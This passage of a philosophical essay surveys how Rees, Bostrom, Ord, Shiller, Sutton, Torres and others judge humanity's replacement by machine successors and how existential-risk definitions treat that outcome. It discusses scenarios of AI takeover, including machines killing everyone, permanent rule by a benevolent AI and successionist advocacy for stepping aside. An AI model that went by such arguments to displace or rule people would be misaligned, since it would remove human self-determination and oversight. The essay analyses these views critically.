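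The wording of Bostrom's definition alone wouldn't have changed the question, because it mentions potential but not values. Values enter through two of his classes of risk, shrieks and whimpers, which were his real contribution here. Asimov and Leslie had not separated good machine successors from bad ones in their lists. The move towards values was already under way, but Bostrom brought it into the study of catastrophe by listing the slow loss of everything people value alongside nuclear war and asteroids.

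## How later catalogues and definitions treated machine successors, 2003 to 2020

Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* came out a year after Bostrom put the slow loss of human values on his list of disasters. Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote for a general audience and did not formally define what he feared, so readers have to infer his view of machine successors from his examples.

### Rees and the first land animals

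Martin Rees counted intelligent machines as a danger, but they were hardly his main subject. The Independent's review of *Our Final Century* lists super-intelligent robots among the book's threats, alongside genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology. The American edition, *Our Final Hour* (2003), gives asteroids their own chapter, but none of its chapter titles mentions robots.

Rees also considered what a disaster would prevent. He compared humans to the first animals that crawled onto dry land, more than three hundred million years ago. He called those animals "unprepossessing brutes", but wiping them out would have jeopardized the evolution of land animals. He thought the potential of posthuman life was so immense that nobody, however misanthropic, would want humans to foreclose it.

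If people are like those animals, it may be no tragedy for them to disappear once their descendants are flourishing. Nobody mourns the species that first came ashore. But we are glad it survived, because we are among its descendants. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Hanson about evolution and human values. We have no guarantee that we would be glad of whatever comes after us.

Elsewhere in the book, Rees contrasted a future of "ever more complex and subtle forms of life" with one of "nothing but base matter". He seems to have put machines on the hopeful side. Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion* presents a similar choice as imaginary aliens might see it. They might hear a final squeal from the Earth and then silence, or they might see life spread across the galaxy by means of "genetically engineered life or exotic machines". Conscious machines that inherited the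 Earth peacefully would clearly belong to the ending in which life spreads. Unconscious machines might too, since they could be just as complex and subtle, though a critic could reply that they were only base matter in an elaborate arrangement.

Rees's best-known claim, that "our present civilisation on Earth" has no better than an even chance of lasting the century, also leaves unclear whether he counted replacement by machines as a catastrophe. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reports this as the odds that "we shall survive". A peaceful robot takeover would presumably end our present civilisation, yet Rees might have thought that the most important part of humanity's future had survived.

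### Robots that can appreciate the universe

In an interview for the University of Cambridge, Rees said it was quite likely that machines would take over within a few centuries and then have billions of years ahead of them. Organic intelligence would then have occupied only a "thin sliver" of time between early life and the machines. In another conversation, excerpted in The Marginalian (2017), he hoped that our successors would understand the world better than we do. Clever computers that feel nothing might fulfil that hope if understanding requires only the right theories.

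By mid-2026 he was asking more of machine successors. In an interview with Manolis Andriotakis for the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, he said that extremely clever electronic robots might eventually replace humans, and that whether people should welcome this depends largely on whether the robots are conscious and self-aware. It would be very sad, he said, if they couldn't appreciate the wonder and beauty of the universe, but if they could do so even more than humans, people should welcome their eventual dominance. He added that his own views were still open.

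Leslie had raised the same doubt thirty years earlier, as an objection to people who hoped for replacement. Unlike Leslie's article, Rees says what would follow if the doubt were mistaken. He also requires more than consciousness, because a robot could be conscious and contented without taking any interest in the stars. Rees has studied the stars for six decades, and this may have influenced the kind of successor he described.

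He has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how to tell whether a robot is conscious. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that once robots could observe and interpret their surroundings as well as people do, there would be no more reason "to disparage them as zombies" than to think of other people that way. By that standard, almost any robots able to take over would count as conscious. In 2026 he said that intelligence can reach a very high level without consciousness, and that consciousness may exist only in beings with biological bodies, which would rule out all electronic robots.

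A podcast interview with Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The wording may be the host's, and it goes further than what Rees said in 2026. Someone can be glad that conscious robots will eventually predominate without thinking that people ought to make way for them, since a galaxy has room for both.

Rees also told Andriotakis that if humans are the only self-aware species in the galaxy, they have a duty not to extinguish themselves, since their descendants might spread throughout it. He expects those descendants to be posthuman and most probably electronic. But if electronic beings can't be self-aware, those descendants could fill the galaxy and self-awareness would still have disappeared from it.

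### Two standards in one volume

Rees wrote the *Foreword* (2008) to a collection of papers by 25 experts that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. Rees reminded readers that humans are not the culmination of evolution and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. He thought this century might be a defining moment because, for the first time, one species could jeopardise "not only itself but also life's immense potential". By writing "not only itself", Rees counts the end of humanity as a loss in its own right, which a machine civilisation couldn't make up for even if it fulfilled life's potential.

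The publisher's description of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* defines such a risk as one that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale", and lists general artificial intelligence among the examples. In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest, as a rough guide, that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses would count as a global catastrophe, and that ten thousand deaths or ten billion dollars would not. The opening case falls far below this threshold, whether or not the machines are conscious, because nobody dies early and the economy is larger than ever.

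The introduction also defines existential risk, but the editors changed the 2002 wording. They kept the extinction of intelligent life from Earth but replaced lost potential with a permanent and drastic reduction in its "quality of life", compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Replacement by conscious machines with good lives would not be such a reduction. Unconscious machines have no quality of life, so if nobody else were left, the reduction would be about as drastic as possible. The editors regard existential risks as a particularly severe kind of global catastrophic risk, but a quiet takeover by unconscious machines seems to be existential without causing any death or destruction.

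Yudkowsky's chapter in the volume distinguishes two ways the builders of such machines could fail. The failure is technical if the machine doesn't work as its makers expected, and philosophical if it does exactly what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. People who tried to build worthy heirs and got a paperclip maker would have failed technically. If they wanted only cleverness in their heirs and got very clever heirs that felt nothing, the failure would be philosophical, and testing the machines against the original plan wouldn't reveal it.

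Bostrom dropped the phrase "quality of life" and returned to curtailed potential in *The Future of Humanity* and the abstract of *Dinosaurs, dodos, humans?* (2009). In *The Future of Humanity*, he describes existential disasters, then supposes that people avoid them and asks what might become of humanity. He then says that humanity's remoter future "might be dominated by artificial minds", and calls them our mind children. So he thought machines could come to dominate after humanity had escaped disaster, and he still called that future humanity's.

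The paper ends with a sphere of technology expanding from the Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom says that this might look simple and predictable from the outside, but that the kinds of lives and experiences "(if any)" inside it would depend on how the process began and developed. Two such spheres could look identical to a distant astronomer even if one was full of happy minds and the other had none. The definition Bostrom was still using did not clearly distinguish them.

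### "Premature" and "desirable"

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in *Global Policy*, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that could bring about the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth, or could drastically and irreversibly destroy that life's "potential for desirable future development".

Extinction is premature, in this sense, if it comes before a civilisation reaches technological maturity, when it has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. The definition itself now excludes a natural end after a long and successful future, an exception Bostrom had to explain separately in 2002.

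"Premature" may also matter a good deal in the opening case if only people count as intelligent life. A society whose machines are settling other stars might already be close to technological maturity when the last human dies, and the extinction would then not be premature. If the machines count too, intelligent life has not gone extinct and the word makes no difference.

Adding the word "desirable" makes a larger difference. Under a literal reading of the 2002 definition, nothing was lost if unconscious machines ran everything. Once the potential has to be for desirable development, the machines' power alone doesn't preserve it.

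Bostrom also said that by "humanity" he meant intelligent life from Earth, not the biological species. An endnote defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. This excludes Torres's chimpanzees, but a machine might develop all four without feeling anything. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what we have reason to value. If people evolved or altered themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". He thought such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

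That passage is about what humans might turn into, so it doesn't directly cover robots that people build. The best evidence on those is Bostrom's example of a future gone wrong, in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but is built without consciousness. He says that world might be rich and capable, but nobody would live there in the sense that matters. If he had thought replacement was a disaster in itself, he wouldn't have needed to make the machines unconscious.

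Bostrom places this example in one of four new classes, which replace the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In the table below, the third example of what machines might do is his, and the others are illustrations.

| Class | What goes wrong | What machines might do |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before technological maturity | Mindless self-copying devices consume all life and then stop |
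| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A machine government forbids research for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events ruin | Happy machines inherit the Earth and then destroy one another |

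Flawed realisation comes in two forms. In the first, which Bostrom calls unconsummated, a civilisation has mature technology but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. Consciousness might be missing altogether, or there might be much less of it than there could have been. Conscious minds might be plentiful but far less happy than they could be, or very happy but lacking some other essential ingredient. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would be an example of the last.

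The other form, ephemeral realisation, begins well but is bound to decay because of how it began. Bostrom's uploads who outsource their minds piece by piece, until nobody experiences anything, could be an example. Their fate would count as ephemeral realisation if it was inevitable from the start, but as subsequent ruination if it resulted from a later mistake they could have avoided. The events might be exactly the same in both cases, so it could be hard to say which had happened.

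Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, peaceful inheritance by conscious machines is therefore not automatically a success. Ten billion contented robots who have mature technology but never leave the Solar System would achieve only a tiny fraction of what they might have. This looks like an existential catastrophe by his test, though few people would list it with asteroid strikes. Humans who spent a billion peaceful years on Earth would fail his 2002 definition in the same way, so he held machines to the same standard as humans.

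Under the extinction half of the new definition, Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theory of value would regard it as fairly benign, because he doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered. A universal decision to stop having children, which was no disaster under the 2002 definition if Silenus was right, therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition whether he was right or not.

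Whether inheritance by unconscious machines counts as a catastrophe depends on which half of the definition applies. If the machines count as intelligent life, as the endnote suggests, there has been no extinction, and the question is whether their development is desirable. Most people would say no, but a strict negative utilitarian could say yes, since nobody suffers. If the machines don't count, and humans died out before technological maturity, the extinction is premature whatever a negative utilitarian thinks. In Bostrom's own example the machines count as intelligent life, so even here his verdict relies on the judgement that a future without experience is worth little.

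Bostrom admitted that people may be badly confused about what is valuable. He recommended that they preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise it and to steer the future accordingly. His colleague Toby Ord gave that advice much more prominence.

### Ord's moral agents

Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says that "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that people somehow give rise to, so his definition, like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", is not limited to the human species. He means beings that can respond to moral reasons and decide to do what is best. As far as we know, humans are the only such beings, and he thinks that if they fail, the world will lose its only force pushing towards what is right.

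Conscious machines that inherited the Earth peacefully would be part of humanity, in this sense, if they could follow a moral argument and act on it. Humanity would then not be extinct, and the change would not be a catastrophe provided the machines still had a good future open to them. But if the machines were conscious only as cattle are, enjoying their lives with no idea of right and wrong, humanity would be extinct when the last person died. It is less clear whether this would also destroy humanity's potential. Ord says that the value of what people do depends partly on its effects on other creatures, and filling a galaxy with happy ones might be a considerable achievement.

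Ord discusses unconscious machines in his account of dystopia. He counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if there is no way out of it, alongside extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It might be a world that nobody wants, one that a small group imposes on everyone else, or one that most people choose. As an example of the last, he imagines people deliberately replacing themselves with something much less valuable than they realise, "such as machines incapable of feeling". They might do so after a long public debate and a free vote, and be proud of their successors to the end. The scenario in which businesses' unconscious machines gradually outgrow everything else is closer to the first kind, because Ord thinks market forces could carry people into a world that none of them wanted.

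A machine that feels nothing might still understand every moral argument and behave impeccably. Some philosophers would say that this is enough to make it a moral agent, while others think that nobody can really respond to a moral reason without having experiences. If the machine is a moral agent, it belongs to humanity, and its world is a dystopia, even though no one in it is unhappy; if it isn't, humanity has died out. Ord's example suggests that he would call either outcome a catastrophe, so the answer affects only which kind it is.

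Ord's broad definition of humanity matters more in a violent case. Suppose machines killed everyone and then became wise, conscious and kind. They would be moral agents that people had given rise to, so humanity, as Ord defines it, would apparently have survived with its potential intact. Ord would condemn the killing, but his definition of existential catastrophe, like Bostrom's, doesn't cover it.

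Ord wants humanity to change eventually, because staying as it is for ever might waste most of its potential. But he wants people to make themselves safe from extinction first, and then to take as long as they need to work out what sort of future is best before doing anything they can't undo. He calls this second stage the long reflection. Replacing *Homo sapiens* couldn't be undone, so on his advice it should wait, even if the proposed machines seem to be conscious. That advice is stricter than his definition, under which a hasty replacement that happened to turn out well would not be a catastrophe.

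## The argument over replacement since 2007

Ord advised people to wait before replacing themselves with anything, in case they chose badly. By the time he wrote, the philosophers Eric Dietrich and Derek Shiller had already argued that people ought to bring about their own replacement, provided they built the right machines. Moravec, by contrast, had mainly predicted that robots would take over and told people to be glad of it.

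### Build better machines, then leave

A risk catalogue on the History Channel had named artificial intelligence as one of seven possible causes of the end of human life. Dietrich, of Binghamton University, replied in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction". The idea was a little older, since a manuscript of the essay cites Dietrich's 2001 article on building "the better robots of our nature".

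One of his reasons is the harm people do to other species. He cites biologists who think up to a fifth of all species could disappear within thirty years, and concludes that "humans are asteroids". He also points to the harm people do to one another, arguing that many common crimes, including rape and child abuse, have evolutionary causes, so better education would either fail or require draconian measures.

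Dietrich thinks art and science are worth keeping, so he doesn't want humanity simply to vanish. He proposes building machines, which he calls *Homo sapiens* 2.0, that would follow the best moral theories and have no evolved tendency towards cruelty. Once these machines exist, he thinks people should "exit, stage left".

It isn't clear why people would have to die out. If the machines were as good as Dietrich hopes, they could protect other species and stop people from harming one another while humanity lived alongside them. He would need to show that this would fail, or that living under such supervision would be worse than extinction. He also treats human wickedness as too fixed. Murder is far more common in some societies than in others, though their members have much the same evolutionary history.

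Dietrich spends more time on an objection about awe. Designers who wanted machines free of religious or ethnic prejudice would give them a purely scientific view of the world. The machines would never have taken the sun for a god, so perhaps nothing would impress them, and without wonder they might produce no art and no profound science. Dietrich answers that the machines would still have philosophy. Aristotle's philosophical problems have outlasted his biology, and conscious machines would be as puzzled by their own consciousness as people are, which could well lead to wonder. Gray's complaint about thinkers who picture inflated versions of themselves seems to apply here, since a philosopher might hope for such an heir. Both the objection and the reply assume that the machines are conscious, so Leslie's doubt remains.

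### Shiller's premises

Shiller's argument doesn't require people to be wicked, only that other beings could have better lives. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal Bioethics in 2017, relies on these premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
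3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the Earth's limited resources.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

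Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the third at length. He begins with a global warming example, in which one generation enriches itself and leaves its successors a much hotter planet. A different policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would have been born. The people on the hot planet can't say that the other policy would have been better for them, because under it they would never have existed. Most people still think the first generation acted wrongly.

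If nobody in particular is worse off, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues that keeping humans when happier beings could take their place is the same kind of choice. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, and that the benefits must count too, because almost nothing would be permissible if only the harm counted.

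Leslie's belief that good lives are worth creating seemed to favour happy computers, though he did not draw that conclusion in 1996. In making the case for replacement, Shiller cites a 1989 article by Leslie, "The Need to Generate Happy People", among the possible grounds for caring how well future generations live.

Shiller also limits his recommendation by ruling out force and suicide. Artificial offspring could take the place of the next human generation, or humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last. The final humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. This is nearly the same as the opening case, but with the open questions about the machines answered favourably. He doesn't say that anyone has a duty to go childless, only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He allows that people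 may have a right to natural children if they want them, and if enough people used that right, humanity would not die out.

In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that people should replace all animal life as well, because wild animals suffer so much. Dietrich wanted humans replaced partly so that other animals could live in peace. The two philosophers' reasons for replacing humanity could therefore lead to opposite policies toward other animals.

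### Which premise to reject

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that a premise is false, and he invites them to say which one. The views below show what rejecting each premise would involve, though most of the writers were not responding to him.

Leslie in 1996 and Rees in 2026 both doubted that computers would be conscious. Shiller calls this doubt "a very reasonable stance", especially if the claim is that we might never know. He warns that anyone who relies on it alone hasn't addressed the moral question and may have to concede if science learns more about minds. That is true, but people would have to decide about replacement based on what they knew at the time, and extinction can't be reversed if a later discovery proves them wrong.

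Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that designers could easily leave out the failings, and Moravec's 2026 remarks about neural networks add to them. These doubts don't refute Shiller's thesis, which applies only "once it is possible" to design creatures with better lives. But they mean his argument gives nobody a reason to accept replacement by machines whose character is still uncertain.

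One might also reject the duty to future generations. Shiller regards this as an extreme view with few adherents, since it would seem to excuse the generation that ruins the climate. It is also an odd basis for opposing replacement, because someone who owes nothing to people who don't yet exist has no duty to create either happy machines or more humans.

*Eigenism*, a paper from June 2026, challenges the idea that better lives can simply take the place of human ones. It describes how a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might favour replacement because human lives are fragile and need many resources, which could instead support many more contented digital minds. Its example has a hundred trillion AIs that are barely happy. With invented numbers, if each AI has a tenth of a unit of happiness, their total is 10 trillion units, which is more than the 8 trillion for eight billion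 people with 1,000 units each.

Shiller's creatures have excellent lives, so his proposal differs from that bargain, which many people would reject. Another answer, from *Eigenism*, is that individuals matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. This could explain why replacing one population with another is a loss even if the total improves. But *Eigenism* applies the principle to artificial individuals too, so it would also protect AIs once they had contributed something irreplaceable. Until AIs have joined human society, the paper would deny them significant autonomy.

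Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead, as Vinge and Minsky hoped. He thinks that a new design would probably be easier than repairing bodies that evolution did not make easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of land and food. He also considers the value of diversity, and says a token number of humans could stay on in small communities.

That concession weakens his conclusion. Ten million people would be about an eighth of one per cent of the present population, and leaving them enough to live on would take very little from the artificial creatures. So Shiller's reasons support greatly reducing the human population but give very little support to ending it.

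His condition that living people must sacrifice comparatively little is weaker than it looks, because almost any sacrifice by one generation, even a forced one, would be small compared with the indefinitely lasting utopia he hopes for. He still rejects force, so he must believe that people's wishes matter beyond their effect on total well-being. He then also has to consider people who want grandchildren, or want there to be humans after they die. They would lose something that his talk of "relative comfort" doesn't cover.

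### A value that machines could inherit

Humanity may have a value that no amount of happiness elsewhere could match. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value". They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who reasons that if nothing beyond the Earth has value, then life here accounts for all the value in the universe. Kahane adds the common assumption that humans are far more valuable than other sentient life on Earth, so humanity's disappearance would be a loss on a cosmic scale.

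Whether this argument counts against replacement depends on why humans are valuable. Lavazza and Vilaça say it is because humans are sentient, conscious and rational. Shiller could agree and point out that his creatures would be all three. The argument therefore implies that humans would become less precious once something else in the universe was like them in these respects.

Lavazza and Vilaça see this and spend much of the paper on how to build successors. They want to preserve humanity if possible, but they imagine a slow disaster that people can't stop, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus. People might then build robots that imitate particular individuals. Lavazza and Vilaça take this idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her daughter if the girl dies. Since nobody could copy billions of people, they suggest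 letting an algorithm choose whom to copy.

Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious in the way people are, but would still rather leave them behind than leave nothing. The robots might treat one another well, and they might be able to restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of new conscious beings. This is one of the few defences of successors that feel nothing, and it works best if the robots do bring consciousness back. If they only go on treating one another well, however long they last, Leslie's objection seems as good as ever.

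They also consider something closer to Shiller's proposal, a planned replacement by conscious machines that would build a fairer and less violent society. They call it unattainable at present and ask who could decide on it without universal agreement, a question of consent that Shiller mostly avoids by leaving everyone free to choose. So they doubt his assumption about what people can build, but they don't reject his values.

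Their paper reports a deeper objection from another philosopher, Murphy, who wrote in 2016 that what is good for one kind of being need not be good for another. If so, there may be no common scale for ranking an artificial life above a human one. This objection makes it hard to compare people with something utterly strange, but it is weaker against Shiller's examples, because people already regard cancer, cruelty and misery as bad by their own standards, and a creature quite like us without them would plainly be better off.

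### The killing, the species and the future

Lavazza and Vilaça also discuss a superintelligence that destroys humanity. They suggest that it might count as a "super-successor", since people would have created and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. The comparison is apt, but Cain's good descendants did not benefit Abel or make his murder less wrong.

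A machine that kills everyone takes people's lives, ends the species and may destroy whatever good the future would have contained. Each of these harms can happen without the others. If everyone freely stops having children, the species ends but nobody is killed. If a massacre is followed by a flourishing civilisation, people are killed but the future is still good. A peaceful handover to machines that feel nothing kills nobody, but it may leave a future with nothing good in it.

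Torres took up the violent case in 2025, asking why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible. Some philosophers think nothing else is wrong with extinction, and that the word "extinction" just refers to the highest possible death toll. Torres calls this an equivalence view. Others, including Parfit, think that having nobody left would be a further loss. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, also condemn the killing, with few exceptions, but think the world would be better with nobody in it.

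Torres imagines a machine that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, so that the last person dies about 120 years later. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened, while someone who believes in the further loss would call it an immense tragedy. That person might be satisfied if worthy machines carried on afterwards. But if the machines had murdered everyone instead, their actions would be wrong on the equivalence view, however well they used the planet.

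Torres broadly accepts an equivalence view, with some sympathy for the others. This is surprising in a critic who has also written that *Homo sapiens* should survive and flourish, because an equivalence view offers no objection to the opening case, though it offers a very strong objection to any takeover by force. Torres adds that an extinction may hurt more than an ordinary disaster, because people could not comfort one another in the usual way, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Shiller thinks the last generation need not despair, and whether he is right affects how small the harm would be.

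The table shows how the three proposals for successors deal with each loss.

| Proposal | Killing people | Loss of the species | Loss of future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich | Says only that people should leave | Thinks it would help other life | Expects moral machines to continue art and science |
| Shiller | Rules out force and suicide | Would accept a token population | Expects better lives than human ones |
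| Lavazza and Vilaça | Imagine that another disaster is already under way | Would prevent it if they could | Expect robots to preserve part of it |

All three focus mainly on the future. They offer little to someone who objects to losing the human species, apart from Shiller's few small communities of humans.

### Who welcomes successors now

Advocates of successionism, the view that replacement by machines would be acceptable or good, now include people who build artificial intelligence. Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, is a leading figure in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable. His reasons were that no government or organisation runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they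 won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

If these claims are true, humans will probably lose power to something cleverer, but they won't necessarily die out, and Sutton includes "augmented humans" among the possible successors. His reason to be pleased comes instead from the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people are beginning to design minds, which will design others. He thinks people should be proud of starting this.

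Moravec treated the machines' descent from humanity as a fact that ought to comfort people, but Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to regard them as offspring or as strangers. Patel replied to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and nobody would be happy to hand the future to a generation of them. So even if people decide to regard the machines as offspring, they still have to ask what the machines will do.

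When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" He thought it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants. But Patel pointed out that parents teach honesty without waiting for universal agreement. Designers also influence a machine's goals, whether they mean to or not.

Near the end of the conversation Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This fits badly with his first reason for thinking succession inevitable. If nobody can make decisions for the whole of humanity, nobody can stop the change on behalf of the people who refuse it. Even if they don't use the machines themselves, they will have to live in a world where the machines have most of the power.

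Sutton's position has not softened since. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the universe's inevitable next big step and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also opposes centralised control based on fear. At a University of Toronto event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. That may well be right if they are conscious, but freeing them would not require humanity to disappear.

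Daniel Faggella, who titled his podcast's interview with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, puts more conditions on the successor. The podcast's description includes the question of how people should "define and create a worthy successor". The word "worthy" implies that some successors would be unworthy, so he can regard a paperclip maker as a disaster. In a talk in New York, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further. The comparison doesn't imply that humanity must disappear, since one torch can light another and stay lit.

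In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. He explains this view in terms of "potentia", which he takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Shapiro used to believe something similar and finds the arguments compelling, but he now disagrees. He grants that nothing physically special about people would keep them ahead of machines forever. That is a good reason to expect better machines, but it does not by itself show that people have a duty to step aside.

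Some richer supporters have been less clear than Sutton. Torres quotes Google co-founder Larry Page as holding that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has little left to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor suggests that people will have served their purpose, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to them.

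### The opponents, and what the numbers show

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) calls for a new humanism before the successionists win. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying that he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel and the podcast host Sean Illing also discussed how the movement borrows from old religious ideas about salvation, much as Geraci had said of Moravec.

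*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton's talk of courage and an inevitable next step fits this description well. But a comforting belief can still be true, and people may find it just as comforting to believe that humans will always matter.

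*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) addresses the idea that humanity has done so badly that it should let the better intelligence win. It concedes that people have made a world "riven by injustice and suffering for many", but insists that they should not abdicate their responsibilities. This answers Dietrich better than it answers Shiller, because people who have behaved badly can try to behave better, but no amount of effort will make a human body as cheap to maintain as a computer program.

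Other opponents worry about losing control rather than extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently and preferred this to everyone dying. She reports that many people in San Francisco see such a future as one of the better outcomes, and objects that it leaves little room for self-determination. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, gives the current name for the idea that people will, or should, hand control of the future to AI. In such a future, people and the species survive, perhaps very comfortably, but people can no longer decide what happens next, an ability Clarke's nomads had also given up.

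It is hard to tell how many people hold any of these views. Shapiro describes the successionists as a small but growing group. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts public speakers' arguments about AI, including those over whether it will be humanity's protector or its successor. Five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would solve threats to human existence, and four argued that AI could carry life that originated on Earth into space. The speakers came from a selected set of discussions, so these counts show which arguments are in circulation but not how popular they are.

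Polls about danger do not directly measure views on replacement. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* cites a survey published in 2023 in which 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Someone who feared a massacre would be worried, but so might someone who expected a gentle replacement and disliked it. A convinced successionist could expect humanity to end and not be worried.

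### Does the definition hide indifference?

Torres thinks warnings about extinction are misleading when they come from people who define humanity broadly. In 2023 many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres argued that if a machine killed everyone next year, some of those behind such warnings would see the great tragedy as the failure to leave successors who could fill the universe with value, rather than the end of *Homo sapiens*. In their view, as Torres describes it, if worthy successors existed, the end of the species "would be a cause for rejoicing". *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (Torres 2025) makes this charge against Musk and Peter Thiel, among others.

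The charge is right about the wording of Bostrom's definition, which may not count a massacre as an existential disaster if what follows is good enough, as the case of the uploaded extremist showed. *Endgame Philosophy* adds that Bostrom comes close to rationalising the historical suffering of oppressed peoples when he calls lesser harms endurable because humanity could recover from them. "Endurable" is an unfortunate word, though Bostrom meant that humanity could endure these harms, not that their victims did.

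People can use the definition without being indifferent to the deaths extinction would involve. In 2013 the philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Beckstead, writing with Matthew Wage, called the painful deaths of billions a very bad thing about extinction, though "by far, not the worst thing". They thought the worst thing was that there would be no future generations. Bostrom also allowed for moral aims besides reducing existential risk.

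Torres has found a ranking that places people alive now far below the future. That ranking can matter as much as indifference to the living if the two priorities conflict. They don't conflict in most of the cases that worry AI researchers, since a machine that turned everyone into paperclips would both kill the living and ruin the future. They would conflict if a company could get excellent successors sooner by taking greater risks with people alive now. If the successors were sure to be excellent, the definition alone would give the company no reason to hold back, and it would need some other principle for doing so.

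Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* offers a different defence. Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. The magazine suggests that Torres really objects to analytic ethical philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a philosopher's hypothetical as a plan, but it is a weaker defence of a definition, because people use definitions to decide which real dangers deserve money and attention.

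Torres has since widened the charge. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label "successionism" misleadingly suggests that only a few enthusiasts want humanity replaced. Many others reject handing the world to separate machines but hope to upload themselves or merge with AI, which Torres says would also end the species. That would be true if everyone did it, but people who want to become posthuman hope to survive, so they aren't indifferent to human lives, whatever one thinks of their chances. It would be better to ask them what happens to everyone who declines.

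Under the rough threshold that Bostrom and Cirkovic set in 2008, a massacre of humanity is an enormous global catastrophe even if admirable machines come next. If the species disappeared peacefully and left good successors, that would be neither a global catastrophe nor an existential one. Torres is therefore right that these definitions no longer count the loss of the species as such. But on an equivalence view like Torres's own, a peaceful disappearance would wrong nobody, so leaving it out is a fault only for people who value the species for its own sake.
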